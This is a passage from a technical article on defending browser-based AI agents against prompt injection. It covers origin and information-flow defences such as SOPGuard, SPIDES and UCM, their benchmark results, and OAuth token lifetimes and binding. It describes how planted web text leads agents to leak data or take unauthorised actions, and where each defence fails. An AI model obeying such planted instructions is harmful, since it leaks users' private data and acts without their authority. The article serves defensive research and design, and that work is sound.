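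Even a correct list is long for some jobs. Berschadski suggests having an agent log in to several billing platforms and collect a company's invoices every month. Such an agent needs access to most of the finance department's accounts in a single task, so an origin set would exclude little that an attacker wanted.

### Who writes the list

The user knows the task best but may not know which login service or payment processor it will involve. A model can draft the list of allowed sites, and evidence so far suggests that it will usually choose the right ones if the request names them. Meng and colleagues tested three 2025 models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When requests named two or three sites, each model identified all of them at least 99% of the time. When requests named one site, GPT-5.1 was correct 93.1% of the time and the other two made no mistakes.

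Choosing permissions within a site was slightly harder. Across 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, the three models picked exactly the right set of rules between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and category. Some of the wrong choices were too strict. For a task that involved creating a board on the shopping site Shein and then renaming it, one model allowed the creation but not the renaming. Other errors came from misunderstanding, as when a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. CELLMATE shows the user the chosen rules to confirm before the task starts, but this step would catch such errors only if the user read the rules closely.

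## Tracking where the agent's data came from

A list of permitted sites cannot stop an agent from copying the wrong data between two sites on the list. The software around the model has to record where each piece of text came from, and check that record before each action, to distinguish a bank balance from a hotel total.

Computer scientists call this kind of tracking information-flow control, and the idea dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of label that such systems usually attach to data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The simplest confidentiality labels are public and secret. When data is combined, the result takes the stricter label, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted page is untrusted.

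Researchers disagree about whether a website's origin is a good enough label. The browser already knows the origin of every page, so using it as a label takes no extra work. But it is coarse, since all the messages in an inbox share one origin even though they come from different senders.

### The bluntest rule

Trail of Bits, a security company that had attacked several agentic browsers, proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents in its post *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). The browser would list every origin whose content has entered the agent's conversation. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. With one origin on the list, it may send requests only to that origin. With two or more, it may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

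This rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and it would have stopped the attack on Comet, which started on Reddit and moved to Gmail. It would also stop the receipts errand, because the agent could not open the expense site after reading the inbox.

Even so, one of Trail of Bits' own attacks reveals a gap in the rule. The researchers sent a user a malicious Instagram message, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and leaked them. The rule would block sending them to the attacker's website. But an agent that could use the page could also leak them through Instagram's own chat, which the rule would allow because the data never leaves the origin.

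### How SOPGuard works

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, allows transfers between origins if the user approves them. It works in four steps.

1. **Label on reading.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database along with the page's origin. Each entry has an identifier, the text, a set of origins and a list of the earlier entries it was made from. Opening the first hotel email creates an entry with the origin `https://mail.example.com`.
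2. **Pass labels on.** An agent often writes text that appears on no page, such as the sum of six hotel totals. After each response, SOPGuard therefore asks the agent which new pieces of data the response contains and which earlier entries went into each one. The new piece gets all the origins of those entries. If the agent converted a total using an exchange rate from a currency site, the result would carry two origins.
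3. **Compare on writing.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks the text up in the database. If it finds no match, it repeats the second step for that text. It then flags the action if the text carries any origin other than that of the page. Words that come only from the user's request carry no origin and pass.
4. **Ask.** A pop-up names the origins involved and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

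Wang and colleagues reason that approval turns an automatic transfer into a manual one, which the same-origin policy never prevented.

The second step relies on the agent to work out the labels, because the simpler method of attaching every origin in the agent's history to everything it writes would cause unnecessary pop-ups. For example, an agent that read the user's email in the morning would trigger a pop-up when it answered a forum post in the afternoon, even if the answer contained nothing from the email.

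### What SOPGuard stops, and at what cost

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had the agent read pages from 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 origins and then derive three results in turn, sometimes using earlier results in later ones. They ran 100 cases for each number of origins. Human annotators supplied the correct origins. The score was the number of origins in both the agent's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scored 1.

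OpenAI's o3 scored 1.000 with two, four and six origins. Both o3 and GPT-5.4 scored at least 0.955 at every number of origins tested. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with two to eight origins. The simpler method of attaching every origin in the history scored low throughout.

If the agent labels a bank balance as coming from the expense site, a leak to that site triggers no pop-up. If it adds an irrelevant origin, the user gets an unnecessary pop-up. Some mistakes have no effect. For example, if text came from two sites and the agent names only one, SOPGuard still flags it when the agent types it on a third.

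SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both in tests with planted text and in the framed-page test, which had none. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so this result shows that SOPGuard flagged the leaks, but not that a user would have refused them.

To see whether SOPGuard made the agent worse at its work, Wang and colleagues compared BrowserOS with and without it on four benchmarks, using three models and five runs each. Task scores did not differ significantly in paired t-tests, which check whether matched scores differ by more than chance would explain. Five runs may be too few to detect a small loss, but no average score changed by more than 0.012, and some went up.

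SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. With GPT-5.4, the average task on the Mind2Web benchmark went from 132.38 to 135.12 seconds. SOPGuard also increases the cost of using the model, because it calls the model again after each response, but Wang and colleagues don't report by how much.

The paper doesn't say who or what answered the pop-ups in these tests. If software approved every one, the number of pop-ups wouldn't affect the task scores, and the running times would leave out the time a person needs to read and answer them. The tests are therefore good evidence that labelling doesn't confuse the agent, but weak evidence of how often SOPGuard would interrupt someone.

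#### Attacks on the labels

An attacker who knows about SOPGuard can target the second step by planting text that tries to convince the agent that whatever it is about to type came only from the current page. If this works, the origins match and no pop-up appears. In 100 sampled cases, hand-written text of this kind hardly raised the violation rate. Text refined automatically by another model raised it slightly, but needed many more attempts.

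Wang and colleagues give two reasons why this attack is hard. The stolen text may already be in the database with its correct origin, in which case SOPGuard doesn't need a label from the agent. The planted text also has to get the agent both to leak the data and to mislabel it. They accept that stronger attacks may exist. SOPGuard gets its labels from the agent's own model, which planted text can fool, so its protection is probabilistic.

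### The argument against origins

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) argues that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users.

Tracking where data came from is not sufficient because the same origin can contain both private data and a public place to post it. Zverev and colleagues cite the same-site leak of a recovery email address, which SOPGuard never flagged. An attacker may also want the agent to take an action rather than leak data. Clicking "Buy" types no text, so SOPGuard has nothing to compare.

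Many useful tasks move data between origins, so a change of origin does not always call for the user's approval. In one test, the user asked the agent to compare a speaker's discounted price on a deals site with its regular price on a shopping search engine, which meant typing the product's name into the search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, with 33 requests in total. Zverev and colleagues' system, also called SPIDES, made no requests in 21 of the runs. In the other four it made nine, for reasons other than the change of origin.

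The first of these arguments is the stronger one. Wang and colleagues already accept that many transfers are legitimate, which is why SOPGuard makes a request instead of simply blocking them. Needless requests are a matter of degree, and 33 in 25 runs is a little over one per task, whereas the rule fails completely when an attack produces no request.

### Labels for trust and for readers

SPIDES labels individual parts of a page. The user keeps a list of websites whose owners they trust, and those owners add two attributes to the page's code. `data-ifc-integrity` marks content as trusted if the owner can vouch for it and untrusted if not. `data-ifc-readers` lists who may read the content, which can include the user and any number of origins.

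A shop, for example, might leave a product's name and price as trusted and public, mark a customer's review as untrusted, and mark the user's saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. An element without its own label inherits one from the element that contains it. If no containing element has a label, SPIDES treats the content as trusted and public. On websites not on the user's list, SPIDES treats everything as untrusted and public, whatever labels the site's owner provides.

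#### Hiding content

The software around the model also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has seen so far. The context starts as trusted and public. Write its integrity as `I_ctx` and its set of permitted readers as `R_ctx`, and write `I` and `R` for a piece of page content. SPIDES hides the content if

`(I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R`

It hides untrusted content from an agent that has so far seen only trusted content. It also hides private content unless everyone who may read the context is permitted to see that content. The agent sees a placeholder such as `[var_2]` instead.

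The agent can use a placeholder in three ways. It can pass the hidden value to a tool without seeing it. It can ask a second, isolated model with no tools to process the value, and the answer comes back as another placeholder. Or it can reveal the value to itself, and its context then takes on the value's restrictions. For example, revealing a customer review makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task, because a context label can become stricter but never looser.

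This division between a model that plans and an isolated model that reads suspicious text comes from earlier work, including *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, FIDES, works with tools that each do one known thing, such as sending an email, whereas a browser agent mostly clicks and types, and a click may open a link or delete an account.

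#### Two policies

SPIDES checks actions against two policies, which it also takes from FIDES. The first, Trusted Action, or `P_T`, holds when

`I_ctx = Trusted and I_arg = Trusted`

where `I_arg` is the integrity of the values that the agent passes to the tool. In words, nothing untrusted may have influenced the decision to act or the details of the action.

The second, Permitted Flow, or `P_F`, holds when

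`o ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx`

where `o` is the origin that would receive the data, and `R_arg` is the set of readers permitted to see every hidden value in the action. In words, the receiving website must be allowed to read everything that might be in the message.

What SPIDES requires depends on the action. If the requirement isn't met, it asks the user.

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | None |
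| Filling in a form without submitting it | `P_T` or `P_F` |
| Opening a page, clicking or submitting on a site the user trusts | `P_T` |
| Opening a page, clicking or submitting on any other site | `P_T` or `P_F` |
| Running code in the page | Always blocked |

SPIDES applies the tighter rule to clicks on trusted sites because it assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites, so a click elsewhere can't use the user's authority. This rule stopped the recovery-email leak. The address and the public profile were on the same origin, so `P_F` let the agent type the address into the profile. But the planted text had made the context untrusted, so the agent could not click "Save changes". SPIDES blocked the leak in all 25 runs.

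Accepting either policy for filling in forms is permissive. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, `P_T` holds, and the agent may type private data into any website without asking. Zverev and colleagues correctly reason that no attacker can have caused such a transfer, but an agent can also overshare by mistake. For example, SPIDES would not stop an agent that had read a balance on the bank's own site from pasting it into a public form.

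### Masking without tracking

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design, UCM, which hides untrusted content but doesn't track private data. (Zverev is a lead researcher on both UCM and SPIDES.) The agent sees placeholders instead of reviews, comments and similar content. When it needs information from them, it asks an isolated model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so the answer has no room for an instruction such as "log in again at this address".

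On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, the agent completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, at between 1.05 and 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because hiding clutter made pages easier to use. On a working copy of GitLab, the agent failed at tasks that needed free text, such as reporting which feature someone had requested. It recovered when Nikolić and colleagues let the isolated model return text that the user had approved.

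Restricting answers to numbers and dates keeps instructions out but does not make the answers true. UCM suits the receipts errand well because a hotel total is a number and a stay has dates. But a fake receipt for €900 would produce the number 900, and the agent would enter it. Nikolić and colleagues call this a data-flow attack and accept that UCM does not prevent it. They suggest combining UCM with rules on actions and with user confirmation for sensitive steps.

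### The MicroNet test

To compare the designs, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They labelled the pages of the 16 sites that the simulated user trusts. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need data to cross origins, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to steal data and half to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The planted content comes from hostile websites, from other users' posts on trusted sites and from advertisements or other frames.

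They ran everything five times with each of five models: the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The table shows the range across models. Some ranges combine results that the researchers list separately by type of task or attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2–91.1% | 57.5–95.7% |
| SOPGuard | 58.2–93.2% | 53.2–73.2% |
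| UCM | 42.9–67.5% | 4.6–6.8% |
| SPIDES | 67.1–86.1% | 0% |

SOPGuard's result here is consistent with its 0.00 on SOPBench, which contains only leaks from one origin to another, the kind SOPGuard was built to catch. In MicroNet, 26 of the 56 attacks stay within one origin.

SPIDES completed more tasks than an undefended agent when both used either of the two Opus models, and fewer with the other three models. Part of its advantage with Opus came from triggering Anthropic's safety filters less often, which had little to do with information flow. The filters sometimes blocked the undefended agent when a task included login details or a phishing message, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that material from the main model.

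UCM stopped every planted instruction. It failed only against the six attacks that used false data, which succeeded between 43.3% and 63.3% of the time, depending on the model. It completed the fewest tasks because it couldn't pass on free text. Zverev and colleagues also tested a variant, UCM+, whose isolated model can return hidden text as in SPIDES. UCM+ blocked every attack but still completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model, partly because its agent couldn't read a hidden value even when a decision depended on it.

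#### Approvals

SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, about eight times as many as SOPGuard's 0.22. It makes more requests because it covers actions and same-site leaks, which SOPGuard does not cover.

Zverev and colleagues also compared the defences at equal security, following a method from Kolluri and colleagues. They added approval requests to the other defences until each gave the same guarantees as SPIDES, then counted how many tasks each could finish within a given number of approvals. With up to eight approvals, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard and UCM on every model. This compares the principles fairly, but SOPGuard as designed would show users far fewer approval requests and give them less protection.

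SPIDES also cost more to run, at an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for the undefended agent.

#### What the test assumes

MicroNet assumes a worst-case attacker. Once planted instructions reached the model, the test software replaced the model's choice with a fixed series of actions that carried out the attack. SOPGuard's 53.2–73.2% is therefore the share of attacks its rule would let through if the model obeyed every planted instruction. Real models resist some of them, so the figure is useful for comparing rules but too high to estimate a user's risk.

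The test also assumes an ideal approver. In the ordinary tasks, the approver accepted every request. In the attacks, it refused any request the attacker had influenced, and in the false-data cases another model judged whether the attacker had done so. SPIDES's 0% depends on those correct refusals, and the test doesn't show whether real people would judge requests as well.

The assumption that site owners will label their pages may be the hardest to meet. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the descriptions that many sites already provide for screen readers, and Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. But SPIDES also needs labels for who may read each private item, and it treats everything on an unlabeled trusted site as trusted and public. On a trusted webmail service without labels, it would therefore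 treat a stranger's email as trusted text and let the agent act on it without asking. SOPGuard, by contrast, needs nothing from the sites.

### Labelling without the site's help

Software could try to infer the labels. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model a page's structure without its text, so that planted text could not influence it, and asked which parts were likely to hold untrusted content. The model missed none of the groups of elements compared on Reddit, but it missed 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Iqbal points out that one labelling mistake raised the success rate of attacks on UCM from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relies only on instructions to the model.

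*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) relies on the nesting of web pages, in which every button or link sits inside a chain of containers that leads up to the top of the page. For each button or link, a model receives only that chain and the user's task, and decides whether the task needs it. A malicious review elsewhere on the page isn't in the chain, so it can't affect the decision.

If the chain passes through untrusted content, a second check reads it from the top down and stops at the first warning sign, such as a container named "Customer Reviews". Prismata then removes everything inside that container or makes it read-only. In a sample of 5,664 real pages, Villa and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the paths to untrusted content got past both checks. They used language models to label the sample, so any labeling mistakes would affect that figure.

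Prismata cut the average success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Completion was low even without the defence because the tests used the small GPT-5.4-mini on a hard benchmark. Prismata limits the agent to what the task needs, so it doesn't help against attacks that need nothing more. The receipts errand requires reading emails and paying a phone bill, and an attacker could try to misuse those permissions through a fake receipt.

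Iqbal objects that using a model to infer labels from a page's code relies on model judgement again, which labels were meant to avoid. Iqbal's system, INTACT, falls between SOPGuard and SPIDES. It records which script created or changed each element, so it can distinguish an advertiser's text from the site's even when both have the same origin. It also shows the model one element at a time, so that text in one element can't direct a click on another.

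On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. Those that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks. However, INTACT trusts whatever a site's own server and scripts deliver, which would include a stranger's email displayed by the webmail, so for an inbox, knowing which script wrote the text is little better than knowing the origin.

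### Counting the prompts for six receipts

How often would SOPGuard and SPIDES interrupt the user who wants six receipts copied and a phone bill paid? The answer depends on how the sites work. Suppose that:

- a search of the webmail finds exactly the six receipts;
- each expense claim takes a click on "New claim", one action that fills in the whole form, and a click on "Submit";
- paying the phone bill means opening the phone company's site, clicking "Pay" and clicking "Confirm";
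- all three sites are on the user's trusted list for SPIDES and carry labels, and the webmail marks emails as untrusted and readable only by the user and the webmail.

SOPGuard would show six prompts, one for each form, because the hotel details come from the webmail's origin. It would show 18 if the agent filled in each claim's three boxes separately. It would not show one for the phone bill, because the agent only clicks and doesn't type any text.

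For SPIDES, the number of approvals depends on whether the agent has to look at the receipts. In the best case, the hotel, date and total are separate hidden items, and the agent can tell which is which without seeing them, so it can put them straight into the forms. Filling in each form needs approval because the values are untrusted and the expense site isn't among their permitted readers. The clicks don't need approval because the context stays trusted.

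More probably, the agent would have to reveal the isolated model's answers to itself, because that model could find the total in an email but SPIDES does not allow its answers to go straight into a form. After that, the agent's context is untrusted, and every click on a trusted site needs approval. The table assumes that the agent opens the six emails and the expense site before it reveals anything.

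| Step | SOPGuard | SPIDES, values hidden | SPIDES, values revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and open six emails, open expense site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Click "New claim" six times | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fill in six forms | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Click "Submit" six times | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Open phone company's site, pay and confirm | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** | **21** |

Both designs do much worse on this errand than their averages on MicroNet, where 34 of the 56 tasks stay on one site. The errand repeats the same transfer six times, and both designs request approval for one action at a time, so the user can't approve "copy these six receipts" all at once. If the agent paid the phone bill first, while its context was still trusted, the 21 approvals would fall to 18.

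A stranger could raise the number of approvals by sending a seventh email that looks like a hotel receipt. The agent might then reveal the search results to decide which six to use, which would make its context untrusted before it opened any of the emails. Opening six emails and moving to the expense site would then add seven approvals, for a total of 28.

If the fake receipt instructed the agent to pay a different phone account, SOPGuard would probably flag it, because the agent would be typing an account number from the webmail into the phone company's site. If the receipt instructed the agent to forward the user's bank notices to the attacker, SOPGuard would not flag it, because the text would both come from and go into the webmail. SPIDES would ask the user for approval before the agent clicked "Send", but by then the user might already have approved a dozen harmless clicks.

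## What a short token lifetime limits

An agent whose credential does not permit sending mail cannot forward the user's bank notices, even if the user approves requests without reading them. Access tokens allow such limits, unlike session cookies, because the server that issues a token chooses what it permits, where it works and when it expires. Most large services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password.

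### Inside an access token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short pieces of signed text made up of named fields. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, defines a common layout. In that layout, a token for reading the webmail during the receipts errand might decode to this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "user-5821",
  "client_id": "receipts-agent",
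  "aud": "https://mail-api.example.com/",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796116500,
  "jti": "7f3c91d2"
}
```

The expiry time, `exp`, and the time of issue, `iat`, are in seconds since the start of 1970. This token works for 900 seconds, from 9:00 to 9:15 UTC on 1 December 2026. The scope lists what the token permits, here reading mail. The audience, `aud`, names the service that should accept it. The other fields identify the issuer, the user, the program and the token itself.

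The mail service checks the signature against the issuer's published key, then checks that the issuer is the one it expects, that the audience includes the service itself, and that the token has not expired. It can do all this without contacting the issuer. It must also compare the scope with the request, so that a token for reading mail cannot be used to send it.

The layout requires an expiry time but sets no maximum. Bertocci's own sample token lasts about 245 days.

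### Stolen tokens and misused tokens

A token can leak through a log file, or through a malicious or compromised service that received it legitimately. Whoever copies it can use it from another computer, without involving the user's agent, until it expires.

An agent can also misuse a token that nobody has stolen, for example because it obeyed planted text or misread the task. The service then receives valid requests from the right program.

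A short lifetime limits both, but only in time. If a token lasts L minutes and a thief copies it t minutes after issue, the thief has L − t minutes to use it. If theft is equally likely at every moment of the token's lifetime, the thief has L/2 minutes on average. The table also shows how many actions fit into a whole lifetime at one action a second.

| Lifetime | Average time left after theft | Actions in a full lifetime |
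|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 300 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 900 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| 28 hours | 14 hours | 100,800 |

The average time left on a stolen token slightly understates the risk, because an attacker who has compromised a log where tokens appear can copy each one immediately and use it for nearly its full lifetime. A hijacked agent may keep access even longer if its software renews tokens automatically.

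A 15-minute lifetime still leaves time for many actions. If the phone company's token allows payments of up to €60 each, an agent making one payment a second could get through 900 payments, worth up to €54,000, before the token expires. A rate limit of one payment a minute would cut that to 15 payments, worth up to €900. With a total spending cap of €60, the lifetime would hardly matter.

Reading is harder to cap because a single search can return every message the user's bank has ever sent. Limiting requests does little to prevent this, so the service would have to limit the number of messages returned.

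*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, recommends giving each token the least privilege its task needs. It recommends that issuers restrict tokens to particular services, actions and data, and requires services to check those restrictions on every request. Ordinary scopes are often too coarse for this. For example, `mail.read` covers hotel receipts, bank notices and any login codes that arrive by email.

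### Tying a token to a key

Unlike an ordinary token, a sender-constrained token works only for a program that also holds a particular secret key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one way to do it:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key and includes the public one.
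2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. For every call to the service, the software signs a fresh proof. The proof contains a unique identifier, the time, the type of request, the web address and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof matches the request and that the key matches the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log lacks the private key needed to make a proof. Copying a proof along with the token doesn't help much either, because the proof works for only one address and one type of request, and the service should accept it for only seconds or minutes. The service can also record each proof's identifier and refuse any it has seen before.

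A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so on the phone company's site it would be tied to a payment request but not to the amount or the account. A program can also sign proofs dated in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied. A service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept the token without any proof.

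*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) specifies how to move the proof into the encrypted connection. Normally only the server proves its identity when a connection opens. With mutual TLS, the agent's software also presents a certificate, and the token carries that certificate's fingerprint. The service rejects the token if the fingerprint doesn't match the certificate. The service has to be configured in advance to request a certificate, because the token arrives only after the connection is set up. DPoP exists partly because certificates are awkward to use in browsers.

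Both methods address theft but do nothing about misuse. Fett and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run code inside the program can have new proofs signed for as long as the program is online. A hijacked agent can do much the same without running any code, because when it proposes a payment, the surrounding software signs the request like any other.

### Tying a token to a service

Audience binding protects against a service that misuses the tokens it receives. If the expense site were compromised, an attacker there could take the agent's token and try it on the webmail. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, lets a program name the service it wants a token for, and the issuer then writes that service into the token's audience. The webmail refuses a token whose audience is the expense site.

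The protection weakens when one token names several services, because any of them could then use the token at the others. A token requested for the webmail and the expense site with the scopes `read` and `write` also grants both scopes at both services, although the errand never needs to write to the webmail. Campbell and colleagues encourage programs to request a separate token for each service, which means three tokens for this errand.

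Fett and colleagues doubt that audience binding works in practice. They call it "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments and consider sender constraint simpler and more robust. One problem is that the issuer's reply doesn't tell the program which service the token is valid for. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2025) proposes adding that information.

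Audience binding limits an agent's misuse of a token to the service the token was issued for, which sender constraint cannot do. If planted text persuades the agent to present its webmail token to the payroll service, the payroll service refuses it.

### Cancelling a token before it expires

If a user cancels a misbehaving agent's access, the cancellation may have no immediate effect on a self-contained token like the one above. The service never contacts the issuer to check whether the token has been cancelled.

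In Entra, Microsoft's login system for organisations, an administrator who suspects an attack can disable the account and cancel the credentials used to renew access. An access token that the attacker already holds can still work for up to 90 minutes, according to the security company ERNW in Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). For this reason, the UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy*, written for the department's developers, rules out extending the default lifetime of one hour. If tokens lasted eight hours and someone stole one, the department could not end the session until the eight hours were up.

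The alternative is a token that is just a random string, so the service has to ask the issuer whether it is still valid. If the service asks every time, cancellation takes effect on the next request, but every request then requires an extra call to the issuer. Microsoft decided that this would not scale. A proposal for a published list of cancelled tokens that services could check expired without becoming a standard.

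All of this assumes that somebody notices the problem. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. Automated checks can find leaked tokens sooner. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* describes adding a recognisable prefix to the company's tokens so that scanning software can spot them in published code. This scanning can't detect misuse of a token that hasn't been published.

### The case for longer tokens

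Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes but gave up on them as a general remedy, calling them a "blunt object" that made services less reliable for users without eliminating the risk. Its replacement, continuous access evaluation, allows tokens to last much longer, but Entra signals the service to stop accepting them when something goes wrong.

Entra notifies the service if an administrator disables the account or cancels its sessions, the password changes, the user's login starts to require a second factor, or Microsoft's software rates the user as high-risk. The service then rejects the user's existing token and sends the program back to Entra, which can require a new login. The service also checks each request's network address against the organisation's list of permitted locations.

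Microsoft's documentation gives tokens under this system a default lifetime of one hour and a maximum of 28 hours. Daily.Entra.News' *What changed on this day* (2025), which tracks edits to the documentation, records a range of 20 to 28 hours for long-lived tokens. Microsoft says the longer lifetime does not weaken security. In *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, Graslie agrees that the long token is safer than it looks, and calls a short token that can only be stopped at renewal "the weaker deal".

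In Insinuator's tests, services immediately rejected a token used from outside the permitted network in every measurement. After other events, SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds to reject the token, while Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes. These figures come from three measurements per case. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

Few Microsoft services support Continuous Access Evaluation, which allows a token to be cancelled before it expires. Of the 740 services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported it, or about 4.5%. Azure's storage service and its store for secret keys were not among them. Even when a service supports it, the program connecting to that service must request a cancellable token, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly don't. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026)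 argues that after four and a half years they should. Other companies have no public interface for adding support, so an expense site run by another firm could not add it directly.

If a thief gets only the access token, at a random moment in its lifetime, a one-hour token stays usable for 30 minutes on average and a 28-hour token for 14 hours, unless an event cancels it sooner. If cancellation comes five minutes after the theft, events would have to cancel about 97% of stolen 28-hour tokens to bring their average down to 30 minutes. That seems hard to achieve when many thefts go unnoticed for days, although the network check could achieve it for an organisation whose staff all work from known addresses.

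A hijacked agent on the user's own computer does not change the password, disable the account or move to another network. It therefore need not trigger any of the events that end a Microsoft token early, and it could hold a valid token for more than a day. Narrowing the agent's permissions might not help quickly either, because Microsoft warns that changes to a user's group membership can take up to a day to reach its services.

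An organisation can have tokens that expire fairly soon and that Entra can still cancel. Only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens with the extended lifetime to ERNW, and an administrator can bring even those back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

### Credentials that shrink during a task

Microsoft's events all concern the person's account. For an agent, an event in the task, such as the agent reading private data, would be a more useful trigger. Cloudflare, which sells network security services, published a design along these lines in August 2026. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes that software issue a new credential for each task, let it expire by the end of the task, and bind it to a key that the model never receives.

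A template defines each type of task in advance. When a task starts, the software limits the agent to the permissions that the template, the user's own authority and the organisation's rules all allow. Neither the agent nor a person can raise this limit during the task, so more access requires a new task.

Below the ceiling, access can only fall. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet. The organisation lists in advance the events that reduce access, such as reading a protected record, and the permissions each one removes. When the agent requests the record, the software passes it to the model only after every part of the system that enforces permissions has confirmed the new limits.

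The worked example is an agent that has ten minutes each night to reconcile a company's accounts. It may collect a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team's channel.

The processor's report counts as protected. Before the model sees the report, the software removes access to the processor, including the support cases, and leaves only the ledgers and the finance channel. The agent then reads a ledger entry in which someone has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the software blocks the attempt. A separate control blocks direct network connections to the processor. The summary can't carry the stolen data either, because its fixed format allows only status and totals, with no free text.

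The design resembles SPIDES, whose context label can also only become stricter, but this design removes permissions where SPIDES prompts the user. This interrupts the user less, but some work fails as a result. If the agent had found a real discrepancy in the ledgers, it would have needed a new task to report it to the processor.

Silverlock gives an architecture and an example but no test results, so it is unknown how often the limits would block legitimate work. The design depends on classifying data correctly and routing everything the agent does through the controls. Silverlock accepts that data could still leak through an approved destination that has been compromised, or through an output format that is too loose. Silverlock also doubts that anyone can yet build the full set of controls for an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

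### What short lifetimes cost

Shorter-lived tokens must be renewed more often. The table covers a hypothetical 100,000 agents working around the clock, each renewing one token whenever it expires, with renewals spread evenly. It shows the load on the issuing server and the share of agents that would lose access at some point in a ten-minute outage.

| Lifetime | Renewals per second | Agents cut off by a ten-minute outage |
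|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 333 | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 111 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 28 | 17% |
| 28 hours | 1 | 0.6% |

Software can soften the effect by renewing tokens early, but five-minute tokens leave little time for that. Microsoft says long-lived tokens on its Power Platform need fewer renewals and make services more resilient.

Delay matters less for most tasks. A renewal is one extra request, DPoP adds a signature to each call, and a service that requires its own fresh value in the proof may refuse the first attempt and make the program try again. These steps will hardly slow an agent that spends several seconds choosing each click. Asking the issuer about every request, or waiting for several controls to confirm a change as the ratchet does, adds more delay in a task with thousands of calls.

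The service's clock may also differ from the token issuer's. If it runs three minutes fast, the service will treat a two-minute token as expired from the start. Bertocci therefore allows services some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes. Three minutes of leeway adds 5% to the life of a one-hour token and 60% to that of a five-minute one, so there's little point in issuing tokens that last only seconds. For DPoP proofs, a service can avoid the problem by putting its own time into the value it supplies.

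### Three tokens for the receipts errand

If all three sites offered programming interfaces and fine-grained tokens, the errand could run on these:

| Order | Service | Permission | Further limit | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
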